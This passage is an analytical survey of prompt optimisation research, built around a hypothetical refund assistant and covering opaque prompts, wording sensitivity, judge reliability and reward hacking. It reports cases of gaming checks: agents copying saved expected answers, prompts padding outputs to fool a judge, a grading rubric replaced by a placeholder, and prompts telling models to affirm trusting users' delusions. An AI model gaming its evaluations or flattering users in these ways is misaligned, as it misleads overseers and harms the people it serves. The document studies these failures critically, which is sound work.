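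The last token mattered most. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens from each prompt one at a time for as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens out of ten, but they could almost never delete the last token. It usually led into the continuation as naturally as a word in ordinary text does.

They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others were keywords with only a few substitutes of related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada".

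People could also pick out the tokens that mattered. Four raters labelled tokens as important or replaceable, and those labelled important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, against 15 for those labelled replaceable. However, the raters were the paper's four authors, and they could see the continuation as they worked. This shows that people can partly explain an opaque prompt once they know what it does. A shop approving such a prompt in advance would have to predict what it does, which is much harder.

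The results may also be weaker for the kind of model a shop would use. Of the six models in the study, only OLMo-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions, and only 27% of its prompts contained a token that could be removed, compared with 60% or more for each of the other five.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran the evil-twin search on 17 open models and on a small model they had trained on children's stories, whose tokens were whole words. They deleted each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. In most prompts, one token outweighed all the rest. For one string of unrelated words, deleting the final full stop gave a divergence of 16.23, while deleting the next most important token, "Bee", gave 2.75. Punctuation was the most common kind of top token, and ordinary prompts showed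 the same pattern. Tidying a prompt's punctuation could therefore change its effect more than deleting a noun.

They also found that a simple classifier could tell twins from originals with high accuracy using a small number of the model's internal activations, even though the outputs were similar. Kervadec and colleagues had found much the same in the older OPT models. If a model processes two prompts differently to reach the same answer, the prompts may well produce different answers on other inputs, though neither paper tested that.

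The idea of filler tokens seems to conflict with one of the original evil-twin results. Replacing a token with a marker for "unknown" usually changed behaviour more in the twins than in the original prompts, which suggested that every token mattered. The results probably differ because Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements per token. Most of these also did damage, but a minority were harmless, and a test with a single replacement would usually miss those.

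### Soft prompts and their nearest words

A soft prompt consists of vectors and has no wording, but a program can turn it into readable text by replacing each vector with the word in the model's vocabulary whose own vector is closest. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) set out to show that this text can be completely misleading.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They also chose 62 target texts that had nothing to do with these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. Training then minimised

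$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,p_d)$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the usual loss on the task, $p_d$ is the target text, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the training pulls the soft prompt's vectors towards those of the target. The search also started from the target's own vectors.

On four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the target text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with soft prompts trained without the extra term. On TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy was 2.3% lower. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. The nearest words to another prompt, which rated the sentiment of film reviews, read as a line of computer code.

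Khashabi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with correct descriptions of the five tasks as targets. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6%, about the same as with unrelated text, so whether the nearest words described the task made little difference to how well the prompt worked.

This is possible because each word in the vocabulary is the nearest word to a whole region of vectors. A soft prompt can move within that region and change what the model does without changing the words a reader sees. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy than smaller ones, which suggests that the problem doesn't go away with size, although even the largest had only 1.5 billion parameters.

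Khashabi and colleagues trained these prompts to be misleading, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary soft prompt would mislead by accident. But a shop that bought a soft prompt from a supplier could not rely on a translation into the nearest words, which might read "check the order before promising a refund" whatever the prompt did.

### Same meaning, different answers

Conversely, readable prompts that mean the same thing can produce different answers. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine models reworded versions of the same requests across ten tasks. They turned the answers into embeddings and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older and much smaller model. Models with more training in following instructions generally gave more consistent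 answers.

These distances are hard to interpret. They don't show whether any answer was wrong, and they can increase even when only the tone changes. The models also ran at settings that allow random variation, so two answers to an identical prompt would probably differ somewhat. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. The paper's opening example pairs a request for "a brief explanation" of an MRI result with a request to be walked through the scan, and a good doctor might answer those differently.

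*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by using questions with a single correct answer and switching off random variation. One model reworded problems from three benchmarks and another checked that the correct answer had stayed the same, which left about 20 versions of each problem. Eight open models then attempted both the original and the reworded problems.

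Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school maths problems in GSM8K as originally worded. Its score drops to 38.2% if a problem counts as solved only when the model gets the original and every rewording right, and rises to 99.2% if getting any one version right is enough.

The 38.2% comes from a severe test. A model that failed each rewording independently with probability 0.05 would get through all 20 only 36% of the time. Results for single types of rewording are more useful. Across all the models and benchmarks, changing only the spacing made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did the same to 48.9%. The most damaging types were largely the same across models.

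Some of that damage may come from faulty rewordings, because no human checked them. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books is reworded as a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. The paper prints only part of the reworded problem. That part contains no measurements, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the rest contains none either.

Thakur and colleagues reworded the question, not the system prompt, so their results are more relevant to customers' phrasing than to an optimiser's changes to the instructions. They ran GEPA and DSPy for comparison, but on only 15 problems, and looked at the final scores. They did not test whether optimised prompts are more or less sensitive to rewording than ordinary ones.

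An average score can also stay the same while individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions and found that the overall accuracy of leading models barely moved, even though individual predictions flipped. Likewise, the shop's average satisfaction score could stay the same if a rewrite helps five customers in a hundred and harms five others. The shop would then see no reason to look closer, even if the five harmed customers had the largest claims.

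### Formats and judges

Small edits matter most when another program has to read the output. If the refund assistant ends each conversation with an order number, a decision and a reason under fixed headings, the payment system can process the result automatically. If a reply merges the decision with the reason, a person might still understand it, but the payment system might not be able to process it.

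*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* tested edits that changed a prompt's wording, order, delimiters or emphasis but kept the task the same. The outputs had to contain three sections. Some edits broke this format, while others made outputs follow it more closely than the original prompt did, so the damage did not simply grow with the size of the edit. When the prompt left its requirements implicit, failures increased on all five of the study's grading criteria, not only on formatting.

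The same study changed the prompt of the judge, the model that grades the outputs, and had it regrade the same saved outputs. The scores shifted considerably. If a model supplies the shop's satisfaction scores, editing that model's prompt could make the refund assistant appear to get better or worse when the assistant itself hasn't changed. The edit could also change which prompt the optimiser selects.

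*Who Drifted* (2026) sets up a case like this to test methods for telling whether the system or its judge has changed. The same judge model regrades nearly 1,500 answers under a harsher prompt. The scale still runs from 0 to 4, so anyone who sees only the scores can't tell harsher grading from worse answers.

### From token search to readable prompts

Most optimisers that companies now use, including GEPA, have a language model write the revisions, and the resulting prompts are usually readable. *SEPO* (2026) stores each prompt as an outline of steps, with rules attached to particular steps, so it can record which step or rule each revision changed.

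These optimisers won't necessarily find evil twins, even though such prompts exist. A token search can put any token in any position, while a language model mostly proposes fluent sentences, and the optimiser can only select from those proposals. When Melamed and colleagues changed their search to favour fluent text, the prompts became more readable, but the unrestricted search came closer to the original in 70% of comparisons. So the tendency towards gibberish comes mainly from the freedom to choose any token, which an optimiser that works in sentences doesn't have.

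Readable prompts can still contain text that does nothing. Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran their deletion test on the original Wikipedia fragments, and on average they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. An optimised prompt might similarly contain whole sentences that the model ignores, and a reader would have no way to spot them. The analogy is loose, because the test checked only one continuation of about eight tokens per fragment, while a system prompt has to work for every customer. The line about gift cards may still be useful even though it makes no difference to a complaint about a late parcel.

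In one respect a readable prompt is more dangerous than an opaque one. Nobody who reads "Produ bundculesтикcation" thinks they know what it will do. The prompt that Agrawal and colleagues built to make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics was in plain English, and a reader could easily have passed over the change to its format instruction that did most of the damage. (Some optimised prompts openly instruct the model to game its score, which is a separate problem that the next section takes up.)

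The system prompt may not be the only text that acts as an instruction. Many products give the model a schema, which describes the fields its output must contain and can include a note explaining each one. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) measured how strongly models follow notes that contradict the prompt. It used only 48 examples of a simple sorting task and made the contradiction as stark as possible, so its figures may not apply to an ordinary product. But if the refund assistant's schema described the decision field as "approve unless the customer is abusive", an owner who read only the system prompt would miss that instruction.

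### What reading can verify

Reading a prompt is a good way to check what it contains. The owner can see whether the order check is still there, whether a new line contradicts it, and whether the optimiser has added a £10 voucher that nobody approved. A reader can find a rule about a rare type of claim in a minute, while a test might take thousands of conversations to reveal it. These checks don't work on soft prompts and barely work on opaque ones.

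The owner has to run the assistant to find out how often it will do as the prompt asks. The same is true of whether a change of punctuation matters, whether the payment system will be able to process the replies, and whether the assistant will treat customers the same way under two versions that mean the same to the owner. Reading the prompt can't establish these things because they depend on the particular model and mix of messages.

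Reading a prompt is therefore more informative when an instruction is missing than when it is present. If the order check is missing from the new prompt, the owner can reject that version without testing it, because even if the model happens to check most orders, it no longer has an instruction to do so. If the order check is still there, the owner knows that the assistant has been told to check orders, but not whether it will.

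## Why can a higher score come with worse behaviour?

Suppose the shop's optimiser returns a prompt that scores ten points higher than the owner's original on a hundred test conversations, but the owner notices that the order check is gone. The score is better evidence than the owner's opinion of the wording only if it accurately reflects how the prompt handles conversations in which the check would have mattered.

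### What the optimiser selects for

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* averages the intended reward $R$ and the proxy reward $\hat R$ over the tasks that the system faces. For a prompt $p$, this gives

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\qquad \hat J(p)=\mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)],\qquad g(p)=\hat J(p)-J(p)$$

Here $J(p)$ is how well the system really does with the prompt and $\hat J(p)$ is its score. The proxy gap, $g(p)$, is how far the score flatters it, and a negative gap means the score is too harsh. The score is therefore the sum of real quality and the gap:

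$$\hat J(p)=J(p)+g(p)$$

The optimiser receives only a total score, which combines the assistant's actual performance with any error by the scorer. It therefore cannot distinguish a revision that makes the assistant five points better from one that makes the scorer five points too generous.

An error that is the same for every answer, such as a judge taking 0.2 off every score, doesn't change which prompt wins. But if the scorer overrates some kinds of behaviour more than others, a prompt can gain points by producing more of the overrated kind. This is reward hacking, or raising the proxy metric by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. The clearest sign is $\hat J$ going up while $J$ goes down, but a hack can also leave $J$ unchanged or be present before any optimisation starts.

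The paper, by the engineer Vansh Wahi, contains definitions, some short proofs and a calculation on invented numbers. It reports no new experiments with language models, and its real cases come from other work, including Wahi's own.

### A hundred refund conversations

Suppose the shop's satisfaction score comes from a judge model that approves a conversation if the customer seems well served. The judge has no access to the order database. The shop tests two prompts on the same 100 conversations, 10 of which involve orders ineligible for a refund. The first prompt includes the order check, and the revised prompt instructs the assistant to promise refunds at once. All figures are invented.

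| Conversations | First prompt: correct | First prompt: judge approves | Revision: correct | Revision: judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 72 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| 10 with ineligible orders | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| All 100 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 85 |

The score rises from 75% to 85% while correctness falls from 82% to 76%. The proxy gap goes from −7 points to +9.

The judge approves an ordinary conversation exactly when the assistant handled it correctly. It goes wrong only on ineligible orders, where a correct refusal leaves the customer disappointed and a false promise looks like excellent service. Under the first prompt, the judge would have agreed with a careful human on 93 conversations out of 100, a rate most people would accept. The revision then changes how the assistant handles ineligible orders, where the judge is least reliable.

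Four of the ten points that the revision gains are real, and the other six come from the judge's mistakes. A third prompt that kept both the improvement on ordinary conversations and the order check would handle 86 conversations correctly, the most of any, but the judge would approve only 79. Given all three prompts, the optimiser would choose the revision, which performs worst.

The revision scores higher whatever share of conversations involve ineligible orders, but whether it performs worse depends on that share. At 2%, the revision would handle about 83% of all conversations correctly and the first prompt about 80%. The two would be equal at a little over 4%, and above that the first prompt would do better. Even below that point, the owner might prefer the first prompt, because a promise that the shop can't keep probably does more harm than a clumsy answer about delivery times.

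A search that tries more candidate prompts is more likely to find a hack. If each candidate has a 2% chance of containing the instruction to promise refunds immediately, a search over 5 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a search over 50 has about a 64% chance. Once such a prompt is included, its high score makes it more likely to be selected. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "optimization amplification". It is one of three forces in the survey's Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The other two are the compression of a rich goal into a simple signal and the adaptation of a system and its evaluator to each other.

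The survey then calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising with too little information. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* builds on the hypothesis but is more careful, noting that a single number can rank answers well for a particular task. In the shop, the problem is that the judge cannot see which orders are eligible. If it could, it might still give each conversation a single score, but false promises would no longer raise that score.

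### Small edits and nearby errors

Replacing "check the order before promising a refund" with "promise refunds at once" changes only a few words in what may be a two-page prompt, but it reverses the outcome for every customer with an ineligible order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses cases like this to distinguish limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behaviour. The length of an edit is not a reliable guide to how much it changes behaviour.

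A limit on behaviour does give a guarantee, though a weak one. Let $d$ be the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old, averaged over all inputs, and let $M$ be the width of the range that the scorer's errors can span. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$|g(p)-g(p_0)|\le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting prompt. With both rewards between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. The shop's gap moved by 0.16, so to rule out a change of more than that, the owner would have to keep $d$ below about 0.013. That would exclude nearly any revision worth making. An owner who uses a model through an online interface may not even be able to measure $d$.

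Distance also doesn't indicate whether a change moves towards the scorer's errors or away from them. In the paper's example, three possible answers are equally worthless and equally likely at first, but the scorer wrongly gives one of them full marks. The gap starts at 0.33. A change away from the overrated answer, with a divergence of 0.28, lowers the gap to 0.15, while a change towards it, with a divergence of only 0.013, raises the gap to 0.40.

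A larger example, with five answers, compares three ways of optimising for a faulty score. The first can shift probability freely between answers, which roughly represents training a model's weights. The second samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The third represents a prompt and can only tilt the probabilities along a fixed scale, up to a limit. Average true reward starts at 0.31.

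When the scorer overrated two rare, poor answers, heavy sampling first raised true reward to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as it kept finding the rarest one. The prompt stand-in could not shift the system's answers far enough to cause that fall, and finished with a true reward of 0.60. When the scorer instead overrated a worthless answer that the system already gave half the time, the prompt stand-in finished with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

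These calculations use made-up distributions, and the paper states that real prompts may not work like its stand-in. The lesson is still reasonable for the shop. A language model needs little prompting to tell an unhappy customer that the money is on its way, so if the judge overrates that reply, an optimiser doesn't have to search far to exploit the error.

### Cases from production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives evidence that this happens outside toy examples, drawn from the several months Wahi spent running prompt optimisers on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality.

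In one compliance task, an agent flagged clauses that broke the rules and explained why. A judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, and the optimiser learned this without any hint and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

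Wahi calls the gain pure camouflage, which may be slightly too harsh. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of judge fails an agent that reached the right verdict on a clause, because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. Some of the explanations that failed at first may therefore have been sound, and the original 23.1% may be too low. The optimiser's before and after figures also probably rest on different counts, since none of the paper's ten test suites has a number of cases that could produce both percentages. Neither point makes the score a reliable measure, because it rose by 57 points with no improvement in finding defects.

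A second case began with a bug in the reference answers. A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement "compliant" although mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt to eliminate this supposed error.

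The judge worked correctly in that case, and better judging would not have helped. Because a test case had the wrong label, the optimiser left a rule out of the prompt used for every future contract. The wrong label was an accident, but an attacker could introduce one deliberately.

In one case, an optimiser working on a prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text with no ratings in it, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 every time. Human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the placeholder prompt scored best. A person found the problem while checking the results.

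In the most direct case, the agents that took the tests found saved copies of the expected answers and repeated them. They scored 100% (47 out of 47) on a contract suite, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to the files. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes this as a failure of access control more than of prompting. But prompting can contribute to it, because the optimiser proposed prompts on three occasions that told the agent to read files or run commands.

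All of this comes from one engineer's account of his own systems. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most figures come from single runs, and all the models came from one commercial family. Wahi set out to catalogue failures, so his examples show that an optimiser can do these things but not how often it does.

*PREFPO*, a paper that introduces a rival optimiser, gives a rough idea of how often optimised prompts game the evaluation criteria without really satisfying them, which it calls "prompt hacking". A separate model flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts for this and 37.2% of the new optimiser's. However, the new optimiser's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the model that flagged the prompts has the same weaknesses as any judge. A prompt that repeats a grading criterion may just be describing the task.

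### Can the owner just fix the judge?

In the refund assistant's case, giving the judge access to the order database would remove its worst mistakes. Other mistakes are harder to fix, because the judge has the facts and still weighs them badly. Wahi describes a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge noticed the error handling but praised it as "defensive" and gave the library 4 out of 5. Telling that judge to pay closer attention would probably not have helped.

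Wahi tried to improve the code judge over six rounds, measuring how often its ratings exactly matched reference ratings for 54 code directories. With the original rubric, 46.3% matched. Four rounds of changes, including tighter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, produced match rates between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round he left the rubric alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and the match rate rose to 51.9%.

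He concludes that changing the structure of the output works better than adding advice, but the data only weakly support this. His reported gain of 9.3 points is relative to the fifth round, which was the worst. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is 5.6 points, or three of the 54 directories. A model also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of those directories, after tuning against human ratings of the other 15. It is safer to conclude that four sensible attempts to reword the rubric produced no measurable improvement.

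In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the same difficulty, that self-improving systems assume a reliable metric already exists when often none does. They use a program to search for the metric too, combining small detectors for particular faults until the combination agrees with ten reference items. They then audit the metric against other items not used in the search. People can inspect the resulting metric, but ten refund conversations chosen at random would include no ineligible order about 35% of the time, and the search would then have no example of one to work from.

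### Hacks in plain English

If no scorer is perfect, it matters whether anyone can see what the optimiser has exploited. Biddulph and Carroll argue that this is easier to see in prompts. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), they gave GEPA three tasks with deliberately exploitable reward functions and compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

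The first task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Half the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Answers earned a reward for following the hint if there was one and for being correct otherwise.

In the second, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The model could see notes on whether each user had followed its past advice without question or checked it with professionals. The reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of trusting users and correcting sceptical users.

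The third, Word Chain, asked the model to link words through familiar phrases, as in "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice", and then to criticise its own chain. Because the model that graded the chains also read the criticism, pointing out a weak link could lower the score. The reward therefore encouraged the model to say that its work was fine.

Biddulph and Carroll checked whether prompts optimised with GEPA described the hack, and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. In all three tasks, models that had learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently.

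One of the prompts for Targeted Sycophancy sorts users into "The Skeptic", who consults doctors and lawyers, and "The Believer", who acts on advice without review. It includes sample replies for a user who thinks their tiles are tracking them. The sceptic's reply says there is no scientific evidence for this, while the believer's says that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that signal-blocking pouches might help. The models trained by reinforcement learning also learned to treat the two groups differently, but this very rarely appeared in their reasoning.

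The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, and they expected chains of thought to reveal less in such tasks. They acknowledge that hacking in programming tasks, which takes planning, usually shows up in the reasoning. An optimised prompt also has to convey its strategy to another model in order to work, whereas a trained model can act on a strategy without putting it into words.

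*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contains a less contrived example of a problem that reading the prompt can reveal. Its agents had a channel for asking about information they lacked. For two models from the Qwen family, GEPA's prompts contained rules for predicting what to do from visible features of the task, and the agents could succeed without relying on the channel. Their success rate alone would not have shown that they were doing so. A refund assistant might similarly learn to guess from a customer's tone whether an order is eligible, and anyone reading its prompt would spot the rule at once.

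### Taking the hack out

Once a prompt describes its hack, someone can delete the description. Biddulph and Carroll did this with a language model, which they told to remove the exploitative instructions and leave the rest. They call this prompt sanitisation. It generally lowered the proxy reward, made hacking less frequent and raised the true reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, the sanitised prompt no longer divided users into two groups, but it kept the advice to cite psychology and suggest therapy.

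The refund calculation shows why all three numbers can change this way. Deleting "promise refunds at once" and restoring the order check turns the revision into the third prompt, provided that the improvement on ordinary conversations did not depend on the hasty promises. The score drops from 85% to 79%, while correctness rises from 76% to 86%. The owner has to accept a lower score to get the better assistant. Restarting the optimiser from the sanitised prompt with the same judge would again favour prompts that contain the hack.

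Sanitising sometimes left remnants that still caused hacking, though less than before. In the task with hints, some hints were fake grading scripts. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" remained after sanitising and made the model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a harmless-looking instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the hack can have the same effect without any instruction.

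Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably find such remnants. That seems right for a list of odd jargon but less likely for the preamble in Wahi's compliance prompt, because an instruction to open each explanation with the standard legal terms looks like good house style. A reader would have to know that the judge rewards those terms to recognise the instruction as a hack.

Another weakness is that the prompt may never mention a hack that the model commits unprompted. An early version of Word Chain asked the model to assess its phrases with a ruthlessly critical eye, but the model often skipped the criticism even before any optimisation, so an instruction from GEPA to skip it was unnecessary. For the experiment to work, Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

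The refund assistant could easily have this problem. If the model tends to promise refunds when no instruction prevents it, the optimiser can raise the score by deleting the order check. The new prompt then contains no bad instruction, so a reader who sees only that prompt would find nothing wrong with it. Even a reader who has the original would need to recognise that deleting the check was the hack.

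Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to make long prompts easier to inspect by removing the parts that don't contribute to reward. This helps identify what drives the score, but they did not combine it with sanitising in their experiments. A shop would be unwise to use the shortened prompt, because the line about the fraud threshold would be among the first parts removed.

### Is readability worth giving up weight training for?

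Bad instructions are easier to remove from a prompt than from a model's weights. A shop owner who finds "promise refunds at once" in a prompt can delete it the same day. If reinforcement learning had put the same habit into the weights, the owner would have to notice the behaviour in conversations and train it away.

In two of the three tasks, however, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may not have found them. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the difference by showing GEPA examples of how a model trained by reinforcement learning had handled the same task. This also offers a way to study such a model, since any strategy GEPA copies has to be written out in the prompt. But a prompt that contains no bad behaviour does not prove that the trained model behaves well, because GEPA may have failed to copy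 the bad behaviour.

In a related experiment, such descriptions varied widely between two runs with the same small model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used text optimisation to recover a hidden trait from training data that researchers had selected with a prompt about extreme sycophancy. One recovered prompt included the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say" and scored the maximum of 1.0 for revealing the trait. The other was mostly about being mean, trailed off into Chinese, and scored 0.0.

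Reading the final prompt also doesn't reveal how the search arrived at it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues criticise GEPA for not labelling the hypothesis behind each revision, which makes a failed run hard to diagnose. When they started GEPA from a defective prompt, accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

Readability is still a good reason to try a prompt before training the weights when an instruction can express what the owner wants. Some hacks are easy to find and remove in a prompt, unlike in weights. But readability doesn't make the score more trustworthy, so the owner also needs evidence of quality from a source other than the optimiser's own judge. A prompt can also be more dangerous than trained weights, since a single sentence may describe an exploit that a training run would never have found.

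The advantage disappears if the shop later trains a model on conversations that the hacked prompt produced. The model's weights then encode the habit of promising refunds, and editing the prompt may not remove it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested a similar case by giving models a written list of forbidden persuasion tactics and then training them with a reward only for results. Before training, the list reduced the use of such tactics by 6.2% in one model and 13.8% in a larger one. During training, the models soon returned to the forbidden tactics, even while their reasoning showed that they knew the rules.

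## What happens when the tasks or the model change?

Suppose the shop repairs its judge by giving it access to the order database, so that the score reflects what the owner wants. An optimised prompt can still do worse in use than in testing. It may have scored best by luck on a small set of conversations. Customers may later ask for different things. Or the shop may switch to a new model, and the prompt may depend on quirks of the old one.

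Changing one thing at a time separates these causes. Write $A(T,u)$ for a prompt's average score on tasks $T$ with model $u$. Let $S$ be the conversations the optimiser used, $D$ the wider stream they came from, $D'$ the later stream, and $v$ the new model. The total drop then splits into three parts:

$$A(S,u)-A(D',v)=\underbrace{[A(S,u)-A(D,u)]}_{\text{few examples}}+\underbrace{[A(D,u)-A(D',u)]}_{\text{different inputs}}+\underbrace{[A(D',u)-A(D',v)]}_{\text{different model}}$$

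Suppose the prompt scores 90% on the optimiser's conversations, 84% on fresh ones from the same month, 78% on the following winter's, and 71% on the same winter conversations with the new model. The three causes then lower the score by 6, 6 and 7 points. The owner's original prompt needs the same tests, because the winter conversations might be harder for any prompt and the new model might be worse at everything. The important result is whether the optimised prompt keeps its lead over the original.

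### Too few examples

A prompt that handles 80% of all conversations correctly will typically score nearly 6 points too high or too low on a random sample of 50. Picking the highest-scoring prompt favours upward errors, so the winner's score tends to be too high. The best of ten equally good prompts would score almost 9 points too high on average if their errors were independent, but all ten are tested on the same conversations, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the same problem as a gap between a prompt's error on the training set and its error on unseen data.

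In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy rose across 17 runs that produced an edited prompt by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. Twelve of the runs improved on validation, and three of those did worse on the test, though by only one question each. The optimiser also received feedback on the validation examples, so the gains there could come from fitting the wording to those examples as well as from luck.

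A prompt optimised with a small validation set can still improve performance on new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks, followed by a test on 500 tasks with topics that were not used in the optimisation. The average reward on the test rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation set. Rewards rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66.

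*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse case. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. The paper attributes the drop to severe overfitting, in which the prompts fit the training examples at the expense of other cases. That may be right, but overfitting more often wipes out a gain than causes a loss of 28 points, so the new prompts may also have done other damage, such as disturbing the answer format.

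### Lessons about particular tasks

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether an agent keeps its gains when new tasks arrive. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent types commands to do jobs such as setting up a web server, and each job ends with an automatic check.

In phase 1, each of three optimisers had 200 rollouts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks. The improved agents, with no further changes, then attempted those 12 tasks plus 10 new hard ones. In phase 2, each optimiser had another 200 rollouts on all 22 tasks. Every agent attempted each task twice.

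The optimisers differed in what they could change. GEPA could rewrite only the agent's prompts. Meta Harness edited the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands and collects the results. RELAI-VCL could edit both, and it rejected any edit that made the agent fail a task it could already do.

Wang and colleagues report percentages, which convert into these numbers of successful attempts:

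| Agent | Original 12 tasks, after phase 1 | 10 new tasks, before phase 2 | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

(The middle column comes from subtracting the results on the original tasks from those on all 22. It matches the one figure that the paper gives for the new tasks alone, 65.0% for RELAI-VCL.)

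GEPA raised the pass rate on the first 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. Before phase 2, its agent had a pass rate of 54.5% on all 22 tasks, compared with 56.8% for the unoptimised agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA had overfitted to the first 12 tasks.

The scores alone barely support this. The gain is two attempts out of 24 and the shortfall is one out of 44. Even on the new tasks, two equally good agents would differ by at least three of 20 attempts more than 40% of the time. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the phase 1 score comes from the same tasks that guided the search.

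The text of the prompt is better evidence. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in phase 1 and 195 in phase 2, and the additions included lessons named after individual tasks. The lesson for the web-server task names the file that the checker was likely to request and the folder it should be in. This doesn't help an agent that has to design a protein or extract chess moves from a video. It is less clear why the score on new tasks fell instead of staying level. A hundred lines of irrelevant advice may have distracted the model, or the fall may be chance.

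Wang and colleagues credit RELAI-VCL's results to its rule against breaking tasks that already worked. All three work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Their experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because RELAI-VCL could also change more of the agent than the methods it was compared with. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness did slightly better without any such rule.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. In one set-up, testing revisions before accepting them helped mainly because the optimiser could choose from several candidates. With one candidate per step, the test could only block bad revisions and made no significant difference.

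RELAI-VCL's additions don't mention any particular task, but one is an instruction for the agent to look for nearby test scripts to learn what a checker will request. That advice could help on new benchmark tasks but do nothing for a job without a checker.

### One prompt, several jobs

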